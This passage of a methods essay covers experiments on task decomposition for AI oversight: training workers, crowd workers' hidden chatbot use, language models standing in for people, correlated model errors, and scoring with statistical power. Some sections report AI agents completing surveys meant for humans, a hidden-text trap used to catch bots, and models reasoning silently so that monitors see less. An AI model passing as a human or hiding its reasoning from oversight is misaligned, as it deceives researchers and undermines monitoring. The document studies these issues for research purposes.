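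The participants changed over the seven months of data collection and the consultancies began only in the fifth month, so differences between judges could have affected the comparison of debate with consultancy. When Michael and colleagues controlled for who was judging, the difference between the methods remained significant, but only just (p = 0.049). They did not control for practice, which could have biased the result towards either method, because some early debates had inexperienced judges, while by June most participants knew debate well but had never tried consultancy. Starting both conditions at the same time would have avoided this bias.

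Trained participants still made many mistakes. Michael and colleagues found that, among debates that ended in a wrong answer, the judge missed a clear argument in 38% and stopped after a single round in 25%. The honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of these debates. A similar error rate in a decomposition tree is therefore not necessarily due to isolation, since skilled people who can question two well-informed experts also miss things.

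### A large pool or a small team

Using many people, each of whom sees little of any one tree, limits information contamination, but a few well-trained people get more practice and make fewer errors. Michael and colleagues largely avoided this conflict because each debate needed only one judge. Two or three participants read each story, and each of the others could judge one question about it. A trained group of 19 was enough because there were plenty of stories.

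A tree uses up people much faster. In the earlier calculation, covering a 5,000-character review with a limit of 400 characters per worker took 31 nodes, so a tree without return visits needs 31 people. If everyone takes part only once, 20 such trees need 620 people, all without experience. A permanent pool of 31 people can complete the same 20 trees if each person does one node per tree, and everyone will have worked on 19 trees before starting the last. This satisfies both requirements, but if training takes five hours per person, the experimenter must pay for 155 hours before the first tree begins.

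A researcher can reduce the amount of training by training only the people who need it. Splitting a question into parts that a stranger can answer is difficult, but deciding whether one paragraph mentions a sister is easy. In a tree with 16 workers at the bottom, she could give the other 15 nodes to a trained team and recruit new people for the bottom 16. The results would then apply to a tree with two kinds of worker, so the lone bounded worker in the comparison should come from the trained team. Otherwise the tree may perform better simply because its members are better.

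Workers should practice only on texts that do not appear in the test. They can then discuss their mistakes freely, as the New York participants did once everyone had finished with a story, without revealing anything about the test questions.

### Participants who use AI

Researchers who need several hundred participants usually recruit them through a commercial platform, where some people now get their answers from a language model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use in 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and in 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm individual cases. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure for Prolific, where about 9% of 928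 participants in three studies from 2025 submitted answers they had apparently not written themselves, despite measures to deter this.

Published figures on AI use among online workers can look inconsistent because they measure different things. According to Stanford GSB, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users told researchers that they had used language models in some of their survey work, but this doesn't mean that a third do so in any given study. Phelim Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific, cites a comparison of ten platforms that looked for AI agents completing surveys on their own and detected them at rates of at most 1% outside Mechanical Turk. The comparison comes from a company that sells access to human participants.

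A 9% rate of AI use may be tolerable in a survey, where it affects about one answer in eleven. In a tree of 31 nodes with a different person at each, the chance that at least one person uses AI is about 95%. Even at a 1% rate, the chance is 27%. Participants suspected of cheating in the 2025 studies outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so cheating could make a decomposition look better than it is.

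Researchers can't rely on one method to detect workers' AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from paid participants. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 28 named unusually fast answers as a sign. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took, if anything, longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. The clearest signs in that study were copying the questions and pasting in long answers. Asking people to admit AI use also helped on Mechanical Turk, where 38.8% did so, but nobody on Prolific did.

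Preventing participants from using AI is also difficult. On Prolific, suspected cases fell from 8% to zero when participants were asked to promise not to use AI, but with 50 people in each group this could easily be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made useless answers more common, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy, and at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) combined several measures in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, including an instruction to mention hazelnuts, written in white text that only software would normally notice. Sixteen participants mentioned hazelnuts, but only two of them had a suspicious score on an automatic bot check. Some people who passed every test still submitted identical nonsense.

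Xu and Malkin also tried three commercial browser agents in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused to fill in the survey at all, and Anthropic's Claude refused whenever the survey asked for human answers only. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 such surveys. Agents that finished a survey nearly always said they were AI when asked. Claude's typing produced no keyboard events, a sign experimenters can look for, but newer agents may imitate human typing.

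Detecting AI use is harder in a decomposition experiment because the texts are short. A worker who has to choose between "true" and "false" can photograph 400 characters with her phone, ask an AI, and type one word, which leaves no trace in the log and has no style to recognise. Xu and Malkin thought people were unlikely to retype an AI's answer by hand because this would save them no time on a survey, but typing one word is quick. Paying a bonus for correct answers may increase the temptation. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial of how pay and bonuses affect AI use, due to run until the end of December 2026.

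A chatbot that is shown only one node is limited to that node's text, although it may recognise the document. But if a participant uses the same conversation for every node, the chatbot accumulates more of the tree and can use it in later answers. Limiting each participant to one node per tree prevents this. To keep chatbots out altogether, the experimenter has to watch people work, and Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions with spoken answers. Such sessions are practical for a permanent pool of 31 people, but hardly for 620 strangers who each do one node.

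## Using language models in place of human workers

An experiment with twenty trees of 31 nodes would need 620 people if nobody took part twice. One language model can do that work. A model used this way is called a stand-in model because it replaces the limited human worker that the design calls for.

Some oversight proposals have language models do the small pieces of work, and an experimenter can test such a proposal by using those models. In other experiments, the model stands in for a person. If the experimenter wants to know what someone could contribute with 15 minutes and no background in the subject, she needs evidence that the model succeeds and fails on roughly the same tasks as that person would before she treats the results as evidence about people.

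### What the experimenter gains and loses

A model that starts each node in a new conversation fits Ought's stateless worker H better than any human could, because it keeps no memory of its earlier answers. An experimenter can send it the same node 50 times to see how often it goes wrong. She can also change one word in a sub-question and rerun only the nodes that depend on it, reusing the saved answers for the rest. This makes it much easier to find the node that caused a wrong answer at the root. To repeat a run exactly, she has to fix the model version and the sampling settings. Even then, hosted models can give slightly different answers to identical inputs, and companies withdraw old versions, so the log should contain every output as well as every prompt.

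Fifty runs of a node with the same model measure one worker precisely, but they aren't a sample of 50 workers. A standard error calculated from them includes the model's randomness but not the differences between models, or between models and people.

The main drawbacks are broad knowledge, sensitivity to prompts and shared errors. A current model has learned a lot of law, medicine and film criticism that H is not supposed to know. Small changes to a prompt can alter its behaviour in ways no one would expect of a person. For example, a new layout and wording led Gemini 3.1 Pro to start using forbidden information. If the model misinterprets something, every copy of it in the tree probably will too.

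### From GPT-2 to whole pipelines

In 2019 Ought considered machine learning too weak for open-ended reasoning and ran its main experiments with people. It also trained GPT-2, partly to estimate when a model could take over the participants' work. One project used Complex Web Questions, a dataset with questions such as which of the schools that Ernest Rutherford attended was founded most recently. GPT-2 split each question into sub-questions, Google supplied the answers, and the system combined them. The system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. That figure alone doesn't show how good GPT-2's sub-questions were, because a search can fail on a sensible sub-question.

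Ought's other project used estimation questions like the one about the frog. GPT-2 could learn from human examples only when the examples followed a rigid format, which restated the question as a quantity, named the quantities it depended on and gave a formula. On questions held back from training, the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since dividing the frog's mass by the mass of a cell is as good a plan as dividing the volumes. Ought described both results as weak initial evidence that training language models on decomposition might be promising.

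Ought also wanted to know how many examples it would need. It found that a model's error on new examples fell as a power law in the amount of data, so each halving of the error took k times as much data, where k is a constant. If k is 10, a team with 1,000 human decompositions needs 10,000 to halve the error and 100,000 to halve it again. Ought compared k across several ways of writing down the estimation questions, which helped it choose the rigid format.

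In September 2022 Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer, a Python library for writing and debugging programs that make many language-model calls. Ought's tutorial uses the term "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task. Recipes make large trees of subtasks easy to run, but the programmer, rather than the worker, now has to find the decomposition, which is the hardest step.

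In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt crowdsourcing pipelines with language models in place of the paid workers, who each do one step of a larger task. The models could do some of the steps, but their success depended on the skills a step required, how the model and the task interacted, and how well the person building the pipeline understood language models. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) describes Wu and Zhu's study as a course assignment whose results varied widely with the complexity of the task.

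Whoever builds a decomposition experiment can influence its result, so two teams could run the same tree with the same model and reach different conclusions. Wu and colleagues noted that people and models are sensitive to different things in their instructions. Giving both the same text therefore isn't neutral, since the experimenter has usually refined it on one of them. A fairer method is to refine instructions for each on practice questions, with equal effort, and then freeze both versions. Running the final experiment with several wordings of the model's instructions shows how much the result depends on the wording.

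### Making a capable model act as a limited worker

An unrestricted current model is far too capable to stand in for a hurried person who knows nothing about the subject. The program can reliably limit what the model reads, and experimenters can weaken the model in several other ways.

| Method | Enforced or requested? | What the model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller or older model | Enforced | Much of its general knowledge |
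| Cap on output | Enforced | All the computation behind each word |
| No visible reasoning | Enforced if software blocks it, otherwise requested | Reasoning it can do without writing |
| Fewer tools | Enforced | Everything it learned in training |
| Instruction to play a weaker person | Requested | All its abilities |

A bounded person reads well but has too little time or text. A smaller model also scores lower, but often because it reads poorly, even with plenty of both. For example, someone with 90 seconds to read a film review will understand that "hardly a triumph" is criticism if she gets that far, but a small model might count it as praise every time. Replacing the person with the model could therefore leave accuracy the same and still change which sub-questions the tree can handle.

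An output cap limits how much information one node can pass to another. The program should state the cap in the prompt as well as enforce it, because a model that isn't told about the cap may put its answer at the end, where the program cuts it off. Removing search and a calculator also works as intended, although a model without search may have memorized the page it would have found.

Telling a model to answer as a tired student with no knowledge of film does not ensure that it will have that student's limitations. It can write hesitantly while judging the evidence as well as before, or make deliberate mistakes at whatever rate it associates with tired students. The experiments on simulated ignorance found the same weakness in instructions to ignore knowledge.

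Software can enforce a ban on visible reasoning, but models can still do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and colleagues tested 14 models on 43 sets of questions, using prompts and limits on the output's format to keep them from writing any reasoning before they answered. They also estimated, in many cases with a language model, how long each question would take a person with pencil, paper and a calculator. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes, twice the 90 seconds that Ought's participants had for most workspaces. The human time for questions that frontier models get right half the time had doubled about once a year since 2019 (95% confidence interval for the doubling time: 167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues regard their results as a lower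 bound, partly because being forced to answer briefly is unusual for models trained to reason at length.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured a much larger ability in mathematics. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among tested models was about six minutes. AISI used different questions from Ward and colleagues, so its figures don't extend the same trend line. But they show that switching off visible reasoning can do little to limit a model. H has 15 minutes in all, and GPT-6 Astra can still do more than 15 minutes' worth of work on problems of this kind.

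A ban on written reasoning also restricts models less as they improve. In work at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reasoned better without writing when initial training had made them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes had the same effect. An experimenter who repeats a study with a newer model and the same ban therefore gives the workers the equivalent of more thinking time, without knowing how much more.

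Wang and colleagues also found that later training can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. This limits one advantage of stand-in models, their complete logs, because a log of every character that entered and left a node can still omit most of the reasoning.

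When language models replace human workers, limits on what each worker sees are more reliable than limits on how much it thinks. A model shown 400 characters has only those characters and its training to reason from, however long it reasons silently. Models are therefore well suited to testing whether workers can solve a problem when each sees only a small part of it, but testing claims about workers who have little time to think requires people.

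### Errors that every copy shares

Suppose that five workers each estimate the length of a frog and a program averages their figures. If every worker's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two workers have correlation ρ, the average of k estimates has

**variance of the mean = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)**

The formula for the variance of the average comes from adding the k variances of σ² and the k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by k². If errors are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging five workers cuts the variance to 0.2σ². If ρ is 0.5, averaging five workers cuts it only to 0.6σ², and averaging 20 cuts it to 0.525σ². Adding more workers can't bring it below 0.5σ², the variance from averaging two workers with independent errors.

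Copies of one model can look more independent than they are. If the model's estimates of this species' length center on 20 mm, which is off by 12 mm, five runs might return 19, 20, 20, 21 and 20. Averaging removes the small differences, which come from random sampling, but it leaves the 12 mm error, and comparing the runs can't reveal that error. To estimate ρ, the experimenter needs many questions with known answers.

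Correlation between workers' errors matters just as much when one worker checks another. If each is wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 20%, this is 4% if the errors are independent and 12% if ρ = 0.5, so three times as many errors get past the check.

Shared errors can also raise a tree's score. A tree that needs all 31 of its nodes to be right, with each right 95% of the time, succeeds only 20% of the time if errors are independent. If the errors all occur together, for example because the model misreads one reviewer's irony at every node but reads other reviewers perfectly, the tree can succeed up to 95% of the time. A stand-in model with the same accuracy per node as people could therefore make decomposition look far more reliable than it would be with people.

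Using several different models only partly solves the problem, because different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13%. These are rates of agreement, not values of ρ, so they can't be used directly in the formula.

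Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An experimenter who wants a varied set of models should measure how much they differ, since choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee variety.

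More recent studies also found that different models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because the best model can be identified only after marking the answers. Still, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and voting captured little of that combined knowledge. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small exploratory test in which four models from two companies all failed six of 46 difficult science questions. When models from both companies gave the same wrong answer, they often gave it consistently when asked again, so repeating the question would not have exposed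 these errors.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail in less similar ways. They collected 38 models' replies to open-ended prompts and measured how much two models' replies had in common by compressing them together. They also compared the models' wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar text. Choosing dissimilar models therefore roughly halved shared failure above chance but did not eliminate it. Some of the remaining shared failure may come from questions that are hard for everyone, which would also make people fail together.

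### Weak models as judges

In factored evaluation the limited worker is a judge, and researchers often use a weak model for that role. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models in place of human judges to judge stronger models. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. They also did better with debate than when answering directly if the questions were about a text that only the debaters could read, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

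Later work makes it harder to assume that a weak model and a person would respond alike. Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgments through debate while weaker models did not. An experimenter who had used only those models might have concluded that debate doesn't help judges. Elasky and colleagues, however, found that debate helped weak model judges reward stronger models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The tasks may explain part of the difference, and so may the judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, changing the judge was enough to reverse the ranking of two methods. A study with weak judges therefore supports a conclusion about the judges it used, and several judges of different strengths make a better test than one.

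Kim and colleagues show how shared errors can distort such a study. They graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. A model that got every question right would score only as high as this judge's own accuracy, because the judge would mark a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Less accurate models got inflated scores because the judge marked mistakes it shared as correct, and the inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own company. These judges saw no arguments or evidence, as a judge in a decomposition tree would. But a judge that brings its own opinion to a node can make the same mistake, and if it is a copy of the model that wrote the wrong answer, it is likely to share that model's opinion.

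### Checking a stand-in against people

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in place of the human participants. The models reproduced roughly three-quarters of the main effects. But the effects were usually larger than in people, and when the original study had found no effect, the models produced one more often than not. The last result is the most worrying for decomposition research, where the open question is often whether a second level of the tree, or a different way of asking, makes any difference. If models exaggerate small differences, experiments that use them in place of people will tend to find an effect. Famous experiments may also be in the models' training data, which would make the reproduction rate higher than it would be for a new design.

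An experimenter can check how well a model substitutes for human workers by giving both the same sample of nodes. The sample should include every type of node in the tree, such as splitting a question, reading a passage and combining answers. Both get the same source text, question and limits, and graders don't know which answers came from the model. The experimenter can adjust the model's restrictions until it is as accurate as people, but has to check the match on nodes not used for the adjustment.

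Matching accuracy isn't enough. The table shows made-up results for 100 answers from each group, with 80 right in both.

| Reason for the error | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a relevant phrase | 10 | 2 |
| Took irony literally | 3 | 9 |
| Used knowledge from outside the node | 1 | 7 |
| Ran out of time or gave no usable answer | 6 | 2 |

Giving each node to three people would catch many of the overlooked phrases, and a longer time limit would help with most of the unfinished answers. Neither change would help the model much, because it repeats its typical mistakes on every run. An experimenter who used this model to decide how many workers a node needs would probably conclude that extra workers waste money, which would be wrong for people.

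The researcher should also check whether people and the model find the same nodes difficult. Because people don't agree perfectly with each other, she should compare the model's agreement with people to the agreement between two groups of people. If the two human groups' error rates correlate at 0.6 across nodes, a model whose error rates correlate at 0.55 with each group's is a good substitute. A model that reaches only 0.1 is a poor one, whatever its average score.

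*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) illustrates why the type of error matters as well as accuracy when comparing a model with human workers. In the study, 415 online workers labelled 3,177 segments of scientific articles, with 40 labels per segment. The best combination of their labels was right 81.5% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 83.6% of the time. Adding GPT-4's labels to the workers' raised accuracy to about 87% with two of the eight methods of combining them, which could happen only because the workers and the model made different mistakes.

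The sample size limits how close a match the comparison can establish. With 100 independent answers from each group and accuracies near 80%, the difference between the groups has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Reducing that to 2 points takes about 800 answers from each group. Participants also have to write their own answers, because pasting in a model's answers makes the model look like an excellent substitute for people. Asking workers not to use a model can affect their answers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), workers who were asked this wrote summaries with fewer of the important keywords. Supervised sessions are more affordable for this comparison than for a full experiment, because a few dozen people can answer many nodes each, as long as the nodes come from different documents.

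Even a model that passes on single nodes can behave differently in a tree, where its errors may cluster. To reduce the number of human trials, experimenters can try out 20 designs with models, then run a few of them with people from root to leaves. Those few should include one design that the models did badly on. If people do well with it, the models were a poor guide to which designs to reject. Testing only the designs that models did well on would not reveal this.

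## Combining workers' judgments and scoring the result

People give different answers to the same node, and repeated runs of one language model can too. Researchers who give a node to several workers need a rule for combining their answers into one, and another for combining the answers from all the nodes into a verdict on the root question. These rules can affect the score as much as the decomposition does. The clearest example is Ought's film-review experiment, published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

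### The argument experiment

In each trial, an expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert review and wrote a root claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Some of these claims were true and others false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The same expert then built a tree to support the claim, even if it was false. A depth-1 tree supported the root claim with quotes from the review. A depth-2 tree supported it with subclaims, each backed by quotes. A different expert added rebuttal quotes, meant to show that a step didn't hold or that a supporting quote was misleading out of context.

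Judges who had not read the review assessed one step at a time. For a step from quotes to a subclaim, the judge saw the subclaim, the quotes and the rebuttals, and gave a credence from 0% to 100% that the subclaim was true. For the step from subclaims to the root claim, the judge assumed that all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely that made the root claim. In debate, by contrast, a judge usually considers the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

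Ought made 51 trees about 51 reviews and analysed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. Of these, 24 had a true root claim and 25 a false one. The depth-1 trees had one step each, and the depth-2 trees had 207 steps in total. Ought collected 2,722 judgments: 1,552 at depth 2, 344 at depth 1, and 826 at depth 0, the blind baseline.

### From credences to a verdict

Ought's scoring rule has two settings, a percentile and a threshold, and works in three steps:

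1. Take the chosen percentile of the credences that judges gave for a step.
2. Pass the step if that figure is above the threshold.
3. Classify the root claim as true only if every step in its tree passes.

With four judges, the 25th percentile lies three-quarters of the way from the lowest credence to the second lowest. The table applies the rule to a depth-2 tree with made-up credences, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%.

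| Step | Credences (%) | 25th percentile | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaims to root claim | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Quotes to subclaim 1 | 55, 75, 80, 95 | 70 | Yes |
| Quotes to subclaim 2 | 40, 60, 65, 85 | 55 | Yes |
| Quotes to subclaim 3 | 30, 50, 80, 90 | 45 | No |

Subclaim 3 fails, so the rule classifies the root claim as false, even though the average credence for that subclaim is 62.5%. If the experimenter had used the median instead of the 25th percentile, every step would have passed and the rule would have classified the root claim as true from the same judgments.

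A low percentile gives more weight to sceptical judges, which Ought had reason to want because its judges tended to believe what they were shown. Their average credence was above 50% on most steps, even when the claim was false, so averaging would have let more false claims through.

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so it measured precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. Recall is the share of true claims that the rule accepts, and accuracy is the share of all claims that it classifies correctly. A rule that accepts almost nothing can have high precision and very low recall, so neither precision nor recall is very informative alone.

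Requiring every step to pass lowers recall. Suppose that each sound step passes 90% of the time, independently of the others. A true claim with four sound steps then passes with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.66, so the rule rejects about a third of such claims. The requirement also helps catch false claims. A false claim with three sound steps and one bad step, which judges notice 60% of the time, passes with probability 0.4 × 0.9³, or 0.29.

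The loss grows quickly with depth. If every claim has three subclaims, a depth-3 tree has 13 steps, and a true claim passes 25% of the time. Ought hoped that depth-5 trees would eventually work on a larger set of claims than depth-2 trees. A depth-5 tree with the same branching has 121 steps, and each sound step would have to pass 99.9% of the time for the rule to accept 90% of true claims. The required pass rate would be lower if errors clustered in a few trees, as they do when the workers are copies of one model.

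The rule also treats a bad argument as evidence that the claim is false. If a tree gives three separate reasons to think a critic liked a film, the critic may still have liked it even if one of the reasons fails. The rule is acceptable for a supervisor who wants to accept only soundly argued claims, but it makes recall depend on how well the expert argued.

Automated fact-checkers have the same problem. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes FOLK, a system that accepts a claim only if all its subclaims are true, and notes that a faulty split can produce a wrong verdict even when every subclaim is labeled correctly. *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements by language models, likewise counts a claim as fully supported only if every part of it is supported. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims improved results when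 each subclaim had its own evidence and a reliable label. With noisy labels and less specific evidence, splitting could make no difference or make results worse.

### Results at three depths

Ought searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%, separately for each depth.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
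| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although Ought said it had restricted the analysis to 49. One of the two extra trees has a true root claim and the other has a false one. Without them, the accuracy at depth 1 would be between 63% and 67%.

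The perfect precision at depth 0 means little. Judges at that depth had no evidence, and the rule accepted only two claims. Two claims picked at random would both be true almost a quarter of the time. The 55% accuracy is also unimpressive, since calling every claim false would give 51%.

The precision of 0.91 at depth 2 comes from 11 accepted claims, 10 of them correct. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range of 74% to 108%, but precision cannot exceed 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that such intervals are usually too narrow for small sets of questions, and recommend Bayesian methods or, for a simple proportion, the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval here is 62% to 98%, which is still too optimistic because it doesn't account for the search for good settings.

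Ought also reported what happens at depth 2 with other settings.

| Percentile and threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the median and a threshold of 75%, depth 2 is no more accurate than judges who saw no evidence. When Ought mapped accuracy and precision across all the settings, both were high only in small regions.

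Whole-number percentiles and thresholds allow about 10,000 combinations, and Ought chose the best one for each depth using the same trees on which it reported the results. Some of the apparent accuracy must therefore be luck. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this kind of error in medical studies that pick the best cutoff score for a questionnaire from their own data. On average, this overstated sensitivity, the medical term for recall, by 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. Ought fitted two numbers rather than a single cutoff, with half as many cases as the smaller samples.

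The results still contain some evidence that judges could tell good arguments from bad ones. Ought took the 25th percentile for each step and looked at the weakest step in each depth-2 tree. That step's value was below 25% in nine trees with false root claims and in only one with a true root claim. If the judgments were unrelated to the truth, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 100 experiments. Ought may also have chosen the 25% cutoff after seeing the data, but the pattern doesn't depend on the fitted settings.

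An experimenter can test whether a recall of 0.42 with precision above 80% came from luck in the search for the best settings by shuffling the labels "true" and "false" among the trees, searching again, and repeating this a thousand times. If shuffled labels rarely produce a result that good, luck is an unlikely explanation. The depth-0 data offer a rough check of this kind, since the same search on judgments without evidence reached a recall of only 0.08.

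### How many trees a comparison needs

Depth 2 was 4.7 points more accurate than depth 1. If the two sets of trees were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 9 points, so the result is compatible with depth 2 being much better, no better or somewhat worse. Ought said its results did not show whether the two depths differed significantly. The judges' unequal reading limits also make the depths harder to compare.

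Evans (2020) announced the experiment to other alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. One of them, Wei Dai, later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and that no further update seemed to have followed.

The experimenter can calculate beforehand how many trees she needs. Power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two independent sets of trees with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, a difference of δ between them, and the usual 5% significance level, the number of trees in each set is

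**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²**

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a difference between accuracies of 65% and 70% takes n = 1,372 trees at each depth. With about 50 trees at each depth, Ought could reliably have detected only a difference of about 26 points.

Testing both depths on the same claims reduces the number. Some claims are easy at either depth and some are hard at both, and these cancel out when the experimenter compares the two results claim by claim. Only the claims on which the depths disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on a share D of the claims, the number needed is

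**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ²**

If D is 20%, the experimenter needs about 620 claims, and if D is 10%, about 306. Each claim needs one tree at each depth, so 620 claims require 1,240 trees, compared with more than 2,700 in the independent design. She can analyze the results with McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) names as the paired test for pass-or-fail results. Of 620 claims, the depths would disagree on 124, and depth 2 would typically be right on about 78 of these and depth 1 on about 46.

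Ought used the same claims at each depth, so the standard error of 9 points is probably too large. If the results at two depths differed on 20% of the claims, it would be about 6 points, which is still more than the observed difference. Ought published the full dataset, so readers can do the paired calculation, which they couldn't do from the accuracy at each depth alone.

### Repeated runs and related questions

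A tree's accuracy depends partly on which claims the experimenter happened to draw and partly on which judgments those claims happened to receive. Repeating the judgments reduces only the second source of variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, extends the sample-size formula to cover both and gives an example with 198 questions. When each of two models answers every question once, the smallest difference that the experiment can reliably detect is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question it is 7.5 points, and further repetition can't bring it much lower because the 198 questions are themselves a sample.

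Combining repetition with paired comparison helps more than either alone. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that randomness in the models' answers usually added more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions did. Whether this holds for decomposition trees is unknown, but Ought's judges disagreed so widely that repeated judgments would probably have helped there too.

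For trees of language models, repeating an experiment means rerunning the whole tree, because a small change at one node can affect everything above it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Scores still varied when they set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of output, to zero. With typical variation, detecting a 2-point difference took about nine runs per agent.

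Nine runs are enough for a conclusion about those 500 tasks, but not necessarily about similar tasks that nobody has tried. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, calls accuracy on the tested tasks benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the wider set of similar tasks generalized accuracy. It recommends stating which one a study estimates. A decomposition experiment is nearly always meant to estimate generalized accuracy, because researchers want to know how well a tree would work on new claims, beyond the 49 film claims already evaluated.

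Writing several claims about each review would make it easier to reach 620 claims, but claims about the same review tend to be easy or hard together. With m claims per review and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Ten claims about each of 62 reviews, with ρ = 0.1, would give about as much information as 326 claims about separate reviews. The correlation can be much higher. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared sets of 100 arithmetic word problems. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when all 100 problems came from different templates and 9.2 points when they were ten variants each of ten templates. Ought avoided this problem by using one claim per review.

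The choice of model and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty, which repeated runs with one prompt can't measure. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignore these choices were 53% to 70% too small in tests on safety and political ideology, so the true uncertainty was about two to three times as large as it appeared. This is another reason to spread repeated runs over several prompts and models.

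### Why trees gave the wrong verdict

Ought examined the depth-2 trees misclassified at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It listed nine false claims the rule accepted and 12 true claims it rejected, though the published precision and accuracy for those settings imply that the rule accepted eight false claims. Most of the misclassified trees had more than one fault.

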